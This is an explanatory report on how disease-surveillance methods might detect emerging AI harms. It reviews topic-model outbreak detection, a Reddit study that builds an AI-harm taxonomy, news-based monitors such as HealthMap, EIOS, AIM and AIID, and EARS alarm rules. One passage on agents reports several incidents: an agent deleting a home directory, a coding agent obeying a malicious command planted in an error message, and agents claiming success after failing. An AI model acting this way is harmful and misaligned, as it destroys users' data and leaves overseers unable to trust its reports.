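1. **Learn the ordinary topics.** A topic is a list of words with a probability for each. The software learns 25 from past complaints, and one of them might give high probabilities to "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhea". It starts with a rough guess about which topic each word belongs to, then repeatedly reassigns every word. The chance of choosing a topic is proportional to how common the word is in that topic, multiplied by how common the topic is in that complaint. Words that tend to occur together end up in the same topic.
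2. **Learn the new topics.** Every hour, the software takes the latest three hours of complaints and learns 25 more topics while holding the old ones fixed. The old topics account for the usual coughs and sprains, so the new ones pick up whatever the old ones explain badly.
3. **Assign the complaints.** Each complaint goes to its most probable topic.
4. **Search for clusters.** The software looks for patients who share a new topic and arrived within one to three hours of each other. It tries each hospital separately and all of them together, and does the same for age ranges and for men and women.
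5. **Score the clusters.** It compares the number of cases in each group with a baseline from the previous 28 days.

If C is the number of cases and B is the baseline, the score is:

**F = C × ln(C / B) + B − C when C is greater than B, and 0 otherwise**

The score measures how much better the data fit a raised rate than the usual one. Suppose nine patients complain of tainted coffee when one is expected. If tainted coffee is its own topic, the score is 9 × ln(9) + 1 − 9, or about 11.8. If a standard system instead files the eight extra patients under gastrointestinal illness, where they raise the count from an expected 100 to 108, the score is only about 0.3 and the increase is easy to miss.

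The software compares so many groups that some will score highly by chance. A randomisation test therefore estimates whether the top score is higher than chance alone would produce.

### What the New York tests found

Nobles and colleagues ran MUSES and a keyword method on more than 28 million emergency visits to 53 New York hospitals between 2010 and 2016. Health department staff rated the 500 highest-scoring clusters from each without knowing which method had produced them.

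| | MUSES | Keyword method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaningful clusters among the top 500 | 320 | 246 |
| Clusters a reviewer must read to find 100 meaningful ones | 159 | 225 |
| Highly relevant clusters among the top 200 | 26 | 17 |

"Meaningful" is a generous standard, since it includes road accidents and drunkenness. Only 13% of the top 200 MUSES clusters were highly relevant, meaning they might deserve an investigation. The test also used some hindsight, because the software learned its ordinary topics from a sample covering all six years.

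A second experiment came closer to real use. The software learned which topics were ordinary from 2015 data and then ran on data from January to September 2016, while reviewers rated its five highest-scoring clusters for each day. Every two weeks, one version used these ratings to learn which topics to watch and which to ignore. It found 49 highly relevant clusters, compared with 32 for a version without feedback. It also showed reviewers only three clusters resembling ones they had already dismissed, while the other version showed 78. But at five clusters a day for 38 weeks, reviewers would still have read 1,330, or about 27 for each highly relevant one.

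The method did less well as an early warning of covid. New York confirmed its first case on 1 March 2020, and Nobles and colleagues replayed the data from that day to the end of June. At least 30 of the 33 highest-scoring clusters were related to covid, but the earliest of the 33 came on 17 March and was ambiguous, because its 42 patients had inhaled smoke or were coughing. Lower-scoring clusters may have appeared sooner. For much of the period, the method assigned complaints of cough and fever to its ordinary topics, and the researchers expect this would make any subtle outbreak with common symptoms harder to detect. The painkiller error could be similarly hard to find, because a post about a wrong dose shares most of its words with thousands of posts about other wrong answers.

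New York's health department has since tried a search that needs no free text. The search, described in *Asyndromic Surveillance of New York City Emergency Department Diagnoses*, looks for unusual increases anywhere on the tree of diagnosis codes, from broad groups of illnesses down to single conditions. On the 2020 data, it would have raised a signal for viral pneumonia on 13 March, two days before officials announced that covid was spreading widely in the community. American regulators use the same family of statistics to find unanticipated reactions to drugs and vaccines, according to *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data*.

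The department then ran the search every day from April to August 2025. During a heatwave in June, it flagged admissions for acute kidney failure, and staff contacted dialysis networks. A lasting rise in hand, foot and mouth disease led them to contact child care programmes. This is better evidence than a replay because nobody knew in advance what the search would find. But the method depends on clinicians giving every visit a code, and nobody assigns codes to complaints about chatbots.

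### Sorting 5.7 million Reddit posts

Categories of AI harm have to come from the complaints themselves. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to build them from Reddit. They did the research at Google and used a small Google language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, at every stage.

1. **Choose the forums.** The team labelled 124 posts from 90 hand-picked subreddits and used them to write a filtering prompt. They applied it to a sample of posts from all active subreddits in May and June 2026, then kept the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of posts about AI harms.
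2. **Filter the posts.** After refining the prompt on another 310 labelled posts, they collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The filter kept about 575,000. The team left out posts of fewer than 50 words and all comments.
3. **Code and summarise.** Gemini recorded six features of each post, including who suffered the harm and how serious the author seemed to think it was. It then wrote a summary of two or three sentences.
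4. **Extract concepts.** From each summary, Gemini took short phrases such as "API token leaks", an average of 4.89 per post.
5. **Merge the concepts.** Gemini combined duplicates in batches of 200, over several rounds, until 43,000 concepts remained.
6. **Build the taxonomy.** The team ranked the concepts by number of posts and gave Gemini the top 20,000 in a single prompt. It organised them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
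7. **Assign the posts.** Gemini reread each full post and gave it every category that it rated at least 70% certain.

Rowe and colleagues report a total of 1.6 million concepts, but 4.89 concepts per post across 575,000 posts would make about 2.8 million. The lower figure fits a separate run on 12 months of data, which covered 326,745 posts, so the 43,000 merged concepts may also come from that run.

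The team defined "harm" broadly enough to include fears as well as events, provided that a hypothetical discussion showed real distress, so the 575,000 posts mix first-hand posts with awareness posts. The largest category, user frustration, applies to 45% of them and includes routine complaints about subscriptions and slow responses. Hallucinations and other inaccuracies come next at 16%, followed by psychological distress at 14%. The remaining categories include privacy, cybersecurity, scams, copyright and wrongful account bans.

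Step 6 is the weak point for early warning. A new harm begins with a handful of posts, so its concept could easily be among the 23,000 that the team left out for being too rare. MUSES holds the common topics fixed so that rare ones stand out, whereas the Reddit pipeline uses a language model to organise the most common concepts. For example, Rowe and colleagues found some posts about AI welfare and the concentration of power, but too few to give either topic its own subcategory.

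Two researchers checked a sample at most stages:

| Stage | Sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter | 100 posts | Precision 70%, recall 97% |
| Six features | 94 posts | 81% to 100% correct for five features, 67% for who was using the AI tool |
| Summaries | 100 posts | 93% factual, 96% included the main harm |
| Category labels | 60 posts with 129 labels | 89.2% correct |

The last result covers only labels that Gemini assigned. The researchers did not count the labels it missed, so nobody knows what share of the posts about a given harm reached the right category. They also agreed with each other on only 71.7% of their judgements at this stage, so small changes in a subcategory are hard to interpret.

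### Recalculating the filter's recall

The 97% recall figure comes from a sample of 50 posts that the filter had flagged and 50 that it had rejected. The researchers judged 35 of the flagged posts to be real and found one real post among the rejected ones, so recall within the sample is 35 out of 36. This does not establish that recall is as high across the millions of posts on every subject that the filter reads, where such a figure would be remarkable.

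But half the sample consists of flagged posts, compared with only a tenth of the full collection. Each rejected post in the sample stands for about nine times as many posts as each flagged one, so the single miss should count for much more. Scaling each half up to its true size gives a different answer:

| | Checked | Judged real | Posts in the full collection | Estimated real posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
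| Flagged | 50 | 35 (70%) | 574,761 | 402,000 |
| Rejected | 50 | 1 (2%) | 5,179,744 | 104,000 |

**Recall = 402,000 / (402,000 + 104,000) ≈ 0.80**

This assumes that the filter screened all 5.75 million posts after the team had removed the short ones. The paper's text is ambiguous about the order, but its cost breakdown lists 5,754,505 classified posts, which supports the assumption. If the filter had screened only half as many, recall would be about 0.90.

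The uncertainty from the single miss is much larger. One of the 50 rejected posts checked was real, so the true share of real posts among all rejected posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 10.7% (an exact 95% interval). Recall could then be as low as 0.42 or as high as 0.99, even if the precision of 70% is exactly right. Narrowing this range would require reading perhaps 1,000 rejected posts, which two people could do in a few days.

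The same sample implies that about 172,000 of the 575,000 posts do not describe an AI harm. Rowe and colleagues accepted these false positives so that they would miss fewer real posts, and relied on the final stage to remove them. Yet only 21,629 posts ended up under "Other". Unless the final stage dropped many posts without listing them, most of the false positives probably remain in the named categories. For instance, an ordinary software crash fits the subcategory for bugs whether or not AI was involved.

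### What the categories cover, and whose harms they leave out

To check whether their taxonomy was complete, Rowe and colleagues compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert list with 24 subdomains. They judged that their categories fully covered 13 of these, partly covered eight and missed three: AI welfare and rights, the concentration of power, and environmental harm. In one partial match, the Reddit categories include cyberattacks but not weapons development.

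This comparison is little evidence that the method can find new harms, since everything on the MIT list was already known. Some overlap was also likely whatever the posts contained, because Gemini's training data probably included expert taxonomies. The subcategories that the Reddit taxonomy adds are more interesting. They include unfair treatment of gig workers by pay and dispatch algorithms, and grief when a company withdraws an AI companion. The taxonomy also splits privacy into four kinds of complaint, including one about company secrets leaking through AI tools. A product team could act on these more easily than on a broad heading such as "privacy".

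The taxonomy's coverage depends heavily on who uses Reddit. Its users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and Rowe and colleagues warn that the taxonomy probably underrepresents harms to older adults, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities. They did not systematically test the pipeline in languages other than English. Over 70% of the posts describe harm to the person posting, so someone who never learns that an algorithm rejected their benefits claim is unlikely to appear. The painkiller error would be easier to miss if it mainly affected people in their seventies, who may take more medicines but post less on Reddit.

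Collecting more posts from the same forums cannot fix this skew. It also affects the taxonomy, because the team ranked concepts by how many posts mentioned them. The software could process support tickets or posts from other platforms, though each source would have its own gaps.

### Three patterns over time

The number of AI harm posts rose throughout the 18 months. Rowe and colleagues therefore looked for subcategories that grew faster than the whole collection, and they describe three cases.

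Posts about the privacy and security of AI agents rose steeply in early 2026, as OpenClaw and similar tools spread. One user found that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. In another case, a coding agent met an error message that contained a malicious command and ran the command to "fix" the error, which gave a hacker access to the computer. Many users complained that they could not tell what an agent had done, or that it reported success when it had failed. The X study found a rise at a similar time, which suggests that the rise was not peculiar to X, but greater use of agents could explain both.

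**Workplaces.** Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI made up a steadily growing share of posts. Many of the sampled complaints that the researchers read came from employees whose managers had ordered them to use AI tools without understanding the tools' limits, which left the employees to make the tools work and correct the results. News-based databases tend to miss slow, diffuse harms like this one.

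About 8,500 posts, or 1.5% of the total, express grief over an AI companion that a company had withdrawn or changed. These posts spiked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o, a model many users had become attached to, and again in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good. Smaller rises followed Character.AI's restrictions on users under 18 in October 2025 and its removal of older models in April and May 2026. Some users wrote as if someone had died, while others said they simply missed the model's tone and wanted a choice. More than half of the posts came from three subreddits.

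### Detection or description

Rowe and colleagues write that the effects of these product changes were "legible in our data within days of occurrence" and that their pipeline cuts detection time from months to days. Users did write the posts within days, but the researchers ran the pipeline in August 2026, a year after the first spike in grief, and built the taxonomy from the whole period. The subcategory for companion grief did not exist in August 2025, and it was created partly because of the two spikes it was later used to show.

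The choice of forums also depended on hindsight. The team picked the 1,000 subreddits for their high share of AI harm posts in May and June 2026, at the end of the period. Forums chosen this way will tend to show a lower share earlier, even if complaints across Reddit stayed level. For example, the sample could include a forum about a product launched in 2026 but not one that went inactive in 2025. This probably exaggerates the general growth and may exaggerate the rise in posts about agents, but it cannot explain a sharp spike in a single week.

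Even a working monitor might have given little warning in the companion case. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for a time because of the backlash, so it had already noticed the complaints. A monitor could still have helped before the second withdrawal by showing, in late 2025, how many people the first one had distressed and what they wanted instead.

The study therefore describes these harms well but does not show that the pipeline can detect a new one in time. Rowe and colleagues call the pipeline a "scouting tool" and leave for future work whether users' anxieties predict actual harms.

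Research on detecting new diseases has a similar weakness. Martinez, Rozova and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing*, note that researchers evaluate such systems on how well they identify new diseases in retrospect, as well as on hand-labelled data. Homburg, Danoe and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care*, describe software that searched Dutch doctors' notes from January and February 2020 and found 32 unusual clusters before the country's first confirmed covid case. One contained eight consultations that mentioned a metallic taste, a cough and headaches. The researchers acknowledge that they chose their examples knowing about later outbreaks, and a doctor reading all 32 clusters in February 2020 would have had little reason to pick that one.

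### What a forward-running test would need

A fair test would set a cutoff date and use only posts written after it. The list of forums, the prompts and the existing categories would have to predate the cutoff. So would the language model's training data, because the data for a model trained in 2026 may already include accounts of people mourning GPT-4o.

The pipeline would also need a new step that compares each week's concepts with the old ones and picks out those that fit badly, as MUSES does with its topics. Rebuilding the taxonomy every week would not be enough, because Gemini might name or divide the categories differently each time, and a relabelled complaint would look like a new harm.

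With thousands of concepts to watch, some will rise by chance every week, so the team would have to set its alert rule in advance. It would then record and date every alert, including false alarms, and ask reviewers to rate them without knowing what happened next. Measuring lead time would also require an independent record of when each new kind of harm emerged, which AIM and AIID do not provide because they list individual incidents.

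Researchers can get around the missing record by hiding a known harm and seeing how long the software takes to find it. *Semantic Scan* (Maurya, Dyer and colleagues, 2016) tested the forerunner of MUSES this way on about 340,000 emergency visits in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The researchers removed every complaint with a particular diagnosis, so that the illness became new to the software, then put some back into later data on the schedule that a simulated anthrax release would produce. Across 100 such outbreaks, at a rate of one false alarm a month, the software detected 92% and took 4.97 days on average. The best of three rival methods detected 81%.

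Researchers could do the same with companion grief by removing every post about it from the data, letting the pipeline learn what is normal, and then restoring the posts at the rate users originally wrote them. This would measure how many days detection takes at a stated false alarm rate, which the Reddit study does not provide. The test would still be easier than detecting an undefined harm in real life, because people have already recognised and described companion grief.

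Computing costs would not be an obstacle. The whole Reddit analysis cost $3,515, or roughly six dollars for each day of posts. A partial test may be cheaper still, since the team has already built a taxonomy from 12 months of data. If those months end in December 2025, the team could check whether that taxonomy had a category for runaway agents before the surge of early 2026.

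## Turning news articles into events

Reddit posts can appear within hours of a harm, but usually nobody except the author has checked them. News articles tend to come later, and many give a place, a date and a comment from an official or a company. Counting events from news articles is awkward because hundreds of them can cover the same event, and some describe several. A news monitor has to turn the articles into a list in which each event appears once.

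### From articles to an outbreak

HealthMap is a good example because its designers have described each step. Ahmed, Oviedo-Orta and colleagues (2015), in *Surveillance for Neisseria meningitidis Disease Activity and Transmission Using Information Technology*, explain how it worked at the time:

1. **Collect articles.** Software searched news aggregators such as Google News. It also took in feeds from official bodies, emails from ProMED and other networks, and reports from the public.
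2. **Handle the languages.** A monitor can translate everything into one language or search each language separately. HealthMap had extensive support for seven languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and was adding others.
3. **Extract the disease and place.** The software compared each text with lists of about 250 diseases and more than 25,000 places. It usually settled on a country, state or province.
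4. **Filter for relevance.** A statistical filter put each article into one of five categories: breaking news, warning, old news, context, or not about disease. Only the first two appeared on the map.
5. **Cluster the articles.** The software compared each article with earlier ones from a fixed period. If one was similar enough, it filed the new article under the old one and hid it from the map.
6. **Review the result.** Analysts corrected mistakes and narrowed the location to a city, hospital or school where that helped. The software then learned from their corrections.

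The filter is Bayesian, which means that each word or short phrase shifts the odds between categories. In an invented example, "three new cases" appears in 6% of past breaking-news articles and 2% of context articles, so it favours breaking news by three to one. "Vaccination campaign" appears in 1% of breaking-news articles and 5% of context articles, so it favours context by five to one. If the two categories are equally common and nothing else separates them, an article that contains both phrases is more likely to be context, by five to three.

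Old news and context articles are similar to awareness posts on social media. Warnings are harder to classify because they report a worry about disease, for instance after a flood, before anyone is known to be ill. *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* describes a version of HealthMap that hid warnings along with old news and context. People monitoring AI must also decide whether to hide reports of harms that might happen.

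If 30 newspapers run their own versions of one agency story, HealthMap receives 30 web addresses but should show one event. To group such articles, it combined six comparisons: the headlines' letters, the headlines' words, the disease and place, the country, the time of publication and the category assigned by the filter. Rare words counted for more than common ones.

Software can extract only what the journalist wrote. Ahmed and colleagues found that between 53% and 82% of HealthMap's reports of meningococcal disease in the United States from 2010 to 2013, depending on the year, did not give the serogroup, the type of bacterium that determines which vaccine would protect people. Articles about AI have a similar gap when they name a chatbot but not the version of the model behind it.

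### Three ways to divide the work

ProMED relies on human judgement. *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* (Valentin, Mercier and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a worldwide network of experts who write and share verified reports. It covers infectious and toxic diseases in humans, animals and plants, according to *Sensitivity of an international notification system for wildlife diseases*. An expert can recognise a strange illness that fits no list of diseases. But experts can read only so much, and regions where the network has few members will probably get less attention.

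HealthMap's software posts alerts directly to the public map while analysts are still checking them, so a mistake can be visible until somebody corrects it. But automation lets the system cover far more sources than a team of readers could. *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity* reports that the software queries more than 200,000 sources every hour in 15 languages.

The World Health Organization's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) uses software to collect and tag articles, and each health agency decides which ones matter. In 2022 it collected about 80,000 articles a day from more than 13,000 sources, and at the height of the pandemic up to 200,000 a day, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS)* (2022). By January 2025 it had 27,700 sources, according to its review of the previous year (EIOS, 2025). Version 2.0, launched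 that October, can also transcribe and translate radio broadcasts, according to Health Tech World's *WHO upgrades public health intelligence system*.

The software tags each item with categories from a set of more than 600, such as a disease or a public health measure. It also finds place names, works out which place the writer means when several share a name, and links each place to a geographical database. *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022* describes these steps. Staff then filter by threat, country, source or language, and can pin, flag and export articles. They can also propose new sources and categories, as *The World Health Organization's public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic* explains.

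Most articles that surveillance staff read do not yield an event. Staff at South Korea's disease control agency identified 425 events from 99,945 EIOS articles between June and October 2023, or one for every 235 articles (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*). EIOS has since worked on a relevance score so that users can filter out more irrelevant articles.

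WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources* reports that 120 countries and 30 organisations were using the system by the end of 2025. In Ghana, health, veterinary, environmental and disaster agencies share it and, according to EIOS (2025), verify signals together before passing them on. Each agency sets its own filters, so two agencies may draw different events from the same articles. This suits an organisation looking for threats to its own country, but the number of flagged events then depends partly on whose filters were used.

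### How AIM builds an entry

The OECD's AIM automates nearly all of this work. It classifies an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harmed people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

The articles come from Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 of them a day and groups those about the same happening into events. OECD gave much larger figures in an earlier account, with over a million stories a day from 150,000 sources, and it is unclear whether the two count the same thing. AIM therefore starts with articles that another company's software has already clustered. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what has happened next since November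 2024:

1. **Select the AI events.** AIM takes events that Event Registry has tagged with concepts such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". There are about 1,000 a day.
2. **Label each event.** A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the event's summary and discards whatever seems unrelated to harm. A larger one, GPT-4o, then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
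3. **Label each article.** The same two models read the individual articles, and the most common label becomes the label of the whole event.
4. **Describe the event.** A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and who suffered it. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
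5. **Merge it with existing entries.** Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

To compare summaries in step 5, the software turns each one into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two such lists, a and b, it calculates:

**Cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)**

The numerator multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the denominator corrects for their lengths. Summaries with closely related meanings should score near 1. But summaries of a hundred different lawsuits over chatbots and suicide would also have closely related meanings, so the ten nearest entries may not include the one about the right person.

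In the OECD's own example, the vote in step 3 changes an event's label from incident to hazard because two of its three articles describe hazards. The vote could likewise label an event a hazard when one article reports an actual injury but several commentaries discuss what might happen next.

The pipeline runs daily and keeps adding articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. Step 5 should catch some of them, but the self-harm entries below suggest that it misses many.

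Before November 2024, the software checked whether each sentence described an AI incident involving two particular names. OECD's *Event Registry data* gives the example of a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to stop at a junction. "Tesla" and "Autopilot" form one such pair. This method works for a crash, but a sentence about teenagers confiding in chatbots may contain no suitable pair.

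The definition changed along with the software. The older definition included deviations from expected performance and counted even a simple statistical credit score as an AI system. The OECD is relabelling its older entries with the new method. Until it finishes, counts from before and after November 2024 are not strictly comparable.

In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), 14,530 entries in all. In mid-September, one listing in AIM showed about 17,600 entries, and another OECD listing showed about 17,000. The methodology page gives daily additions as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. Growth since the spring works out to roughly 20 a day.

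Many of these entries do not describe anything an AI system did. Eight of the 17 newest entries in the larger September listing were hazards. One was about privacy concerns over a new Meta product, and the other seven reported warnings, proposals, a theoretical study or announcements, including a speech by the UN human rights chief and a television interview with the head of Anthropic. HealthMap would probably have filed most of them under context.

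The same listings contain two kinds of clustering error, splitting one story across entries and merging separate stories into one. Two entries dated 12 September cover the same call by AI company leaders to slow development. Another entry combines a break-in by OpenAI's agents with a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, though the two stories have little in common except OpenAI.

AIM's published explanations for its labels now mention two categories that the methodology page does not list, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". The OECD has evidently changed its instructions to the models since it wrote that page. Anyone comparing counts over time would need to know when the instructions changed.

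### Submissions and editors at AIID

AIID works more like ProMED. People submit articles, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database. An incident here is an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated.

Mengesha and colleagues report that by spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions and recorded 1,460 incidents. Just 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions. Most of them told AIID that they submit articles they happen to read, although some run keyword alerts or use translation software to cover foreign news. The reading habits of a fairly small group therefore strongly influence what the database contains.

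The AI Incident Database gives each incident a numbered ID, so its growth is easy to follow. *AI Incident Roundup* covers 101 new IDs for autumn 2025 (Atherton, 2025), 108 for the following winter (Atherton, 2026) and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). The gap in the numbering between the last two roundups gives the figure for February to April.

| Period | New AIID incident IDs | Average per day |
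| --- | --- | --- |
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 1.1 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 1.2 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 1.2 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 1.6 |

The latest increase in incidents does not show that harms became more frequent. Atherton, who edits the database, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and then searched back through the local press. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 new incidents come from Kosovo. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the database's researchers happened to be working on. The search also found cases that got little coverage outside Kosovo, which an automatic feed of prominent outlets could easily miss.

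Human editing can be slow. The case of the Meta employee whose agent deleted emails dates from 23 February 2026 and produced more posts in the X study than any other, but AIID did not give it an ID until some time between May and July. For early warning, this delay would matter more than the quality of the finished record.

The five systems divide the work as follows:

| System | Who finds the reports | Who decides what counts | When people check the result |
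| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProMED | Experts | Experts | Before publication |
| HealthMap | Software | Software, then analysts | During and after publication |
| EIOS | Software | Staff at each agency | Before they pass on a signal |
| AIM | Software | Language models | The OECD describes no routine check |
| AIID | Contributors | Editors | Before publication |

### What the self-harm entries contained

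Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for entries on chatbots and self-harm. AIM does not allow bulk downloads, so they fetched the entries in batches of up to 100. They limited the search to American cases that involved chatbots or generated content and had led to death, physical injury or psychological harm.

| Matches for 2025 | AIM | AIID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching entries | 77 | 12 |
| Individual cases | 3, after removing duplicates and composites | 6 |
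| Number of harms | 4, in those three cases | 10,014 to 110,025, across all 12 entries |

Most of the 77 AIM entries covered actual self-harm, the lawsuits that followed, or chatbots' general tendency to respond badly. Entries of the last kind are composites, meaning they describe a pattern instead of one event. AIM averaged about 26 matching entries for every distinct case that remained.

AIID's 12 entries were also mixed. Six described individual people, and three described safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful answers. The other three were composites: an American Psychological Association warning about chatbots on Character.AI, the OpenAI statement on suicidal thinking, and an assessment, covering several platforms, of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The last two of these produced the huge range.

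The range is unreliable even as a minimum, because a user who shows signs of suicidal thinking has not necessarily received a harmful reply. Even the top of the range is less than 3% of the 4 million harmful conversations that Mengesha and colleagues estimate for the year. They are counting conversations, and hardly any of those become news stories unless someone dies or sues.

AIID also had twice as many individual cases as AIM, although AIM has about ten times as many entries overall. The comparison is rough, because the AIM search used narrower filters and the AIID cases included suicidal thoughts as well as physical harm. Still, it suggests that a larger database is not necessarily more complete.

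### Why a crash is easier to count

In April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway. Any article about it would probably mention the company, the city and the flood, and most would appear within days, so almost any clustering method would group them. Reports of an outbreak in one town are nearly as easy to group, because the patients live near each other and fall ill within a few weeks. In both cases, a shared place and date are good evidence of a shared cause.

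Matching articles by place and date fails for AI software that reaches every country on the same day. Suppose the painkiller error makes ten people ill in eight countries over two months. A newspaper in Leeds reports one patient in March, an Ohio newspaper covers another patient's lawsuit in June, and a magazine then writes about both under a headline on chatbots and medicine. The first two articles share neither a place nor a date, so the matching program will probably treat them as separate events. It could add the magazine article to either event or count it as a third.

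The right count depends on what is being counted, and better software would not settle that. If a company releases one faulty update that harms ten people, the correct count is ten for people harmed but one for faulty updates. For a crash, the two counts are usually the same.

Late coverage makes this worse. Mengesha and colleagues note that articles about one incident often appear months or even years apart, as first reports give way to analysis and trend stories. For example, newspapers may report a death in one month, the lawsuit six months later and the verdict the year after. The later articles fall far outside AIM's four-day window.

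Turning articles into events can lose much of the detail about harms at work. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both databases in August 2024, before AIM changed its method. AIM listed workers as affected in 600 American incidents since January 2023. It marked 35% of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25% in the database as a whole. Its label for workers covered people who build AI as well as people whose jobs it changes.

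AIID had no label for workers, so Ledford searched its articles for words such as "hiring" and "workplace" and judged each incident by hand. This left 57 incidents that involved AI's effects on labour. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were. The totals of 600 and 57 therefore reflect different rules about what counts, as well as different coverage. Ledford also points out that some events, such as the Hollywood strikes, attract heavy news coverage regardless of how much harm workers are exposed to.

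A database could handle diffuse harms better by keeping two kinds of linked records, one for each person's case, with its date and place, and one for the suspected common cause, such as a product, a version and a type of error. The Leeds and Ohio patients would be two cases linked to one cause, and the magazine article would be linked to that cause without adding a victim. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, but these are too broad to identify a common cause. A theme such as health would mix the painkiller error with many unrelated problems.

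### How well the labels have held up

The OECD published a test of AIM's older classifier. The classifier had a precision of 89% and a recall of 90% on sentences not used in its training. It was much weaker at describing the harm, scoring 76% on severity and 57% on type.

The 89% figure is weak evidence of how many of AIM's entries were real, because 245 of the 339 test examples were genuine incidents. The published figures imply that the classifier wrongly accepted about 27 of the 94 negative examples, or 29%. The OECD chose negative examples that resembled incidents, so this error rate was surely lower on ordinary news. But genuine incidents are far rarer in ordinary news, which lowers precision.

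The OECD's methodology page gives no accuracy figures for the language models that replaced this classifier. The OECD says on the same page that it does not independently verify information from news outlets.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify AIID's incidents by severity, cause and type of risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports the most detailed recent test of this method. Two expert reviewers each classified the same ten incidents and then agreed on a final set of labels. The team compared the classifications from eight language models with those labels.

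The reviewers often disagreed before their discussion. Their weighted kappa, the measure used to test the X study's scoring, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act. Several models did at least as well as the reviewers on severity without any special preparation, but 0.31 is a low score to match, so this result mostly shows how hard it is to judge severity from news reports.

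The models did worse on the EU AI Act levels, where four of the eight agreed with the final labels less often than chance would predict. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' reasoning and suggest clarifications to the instructions. With five of these added, Opus matched or beat the agreement between the two reviewers on all five sets of labels.

This result is promising but weak. The team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, and for most sets of labels a single incident changes the score by ten percentage points. The researchers acknowledge both problems and plan a larger study with some incidents held back. Mengesha and colleagues ran a similarly small check on the model they used to search AIID. The model's answers differed from people's answers about as much as people's answers differed from each other, but Mengesha and colleagues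 describe the statistical significance as negligible.

The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* found that commentary in news reports led its model to misclassify incidents. The developers therefore had the model list the harms first, then rate their severity in a separate step without access to the articles. AIM's models label whole articles, including commentary, so they may make the same error.

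These tests all concern labels, and none measures whether a system merges the right articles. Researchers could test that by having people sort a few hundred AIM entries into distinct events and then checking every pair. Precision would be the share of merged pairs that describe the same event, and recall the share of same-event pairs that the software had merged. For example, if one death had produced 20 separate entries, the software would have missed 190 pairs.

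## Deciding when a rise is abnormal

Filtering posts and merging articles both produce a count for each day or week. If posts about wrong painkiller doses go from five a day to nine, someone has to decide whether the rise deserves a closer look. Public health agencies make the first decision using an alarm rule, which compares the latest count with a baseline, the count expected if nothing unusual is happening. The rules differ mainly in how they set the baseline.

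### Comparing today with last week

The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which the CDC uses, needs hardly any history. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, give its three main rules. Y(t) is the count on day t:

**C1(t) = (Y(t) − mean of days t−7 to t−1) / standard deviation of those days**

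**C2(t) = (Y(t) − mean of days t−9 to t−3) / standard deviation of those days**

**C3(t) = max(0, C2(t) − 1) + max(0, C2(t−1) − 1) + max(0, C2(t−2) − 1)**

C1 and C2 raise an alarm when their value exceeds 3, meaning today's count is more than three standard deviations above the recent mean. C3 raises one when its value exceeds 2. Some papers also give 2 as the alarm level for C1, because they subtract one standard deviation first. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* explains that this is the same rule.

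Suppose that for 11 days the number of posts blaming one chatbot for a wrong dose is 7, 4, 4, 6, 5, 3, 5, 7, 5, 6 and 4. From day 12 it climbs:

| Day | Posts | C2 baseline mean | C2 baseline standard deviation | C1 | C2 | C3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 8 | 5.0 | 1.29 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 13 | 9 | 5.3 | 1.25 | 2.1 | 2.96 | **3.3** |
| 14 | 11 | 5.0 | 1.29 | 2.6 | **4.6** | **6.9** |
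| 15 | 12 | 5.4 | 1.72 | 2.0 | **3.8** | **8.4** |
| 16 | 14 | 6.3 | 1.80 | 2.0 | **4.3** | **9.8** |

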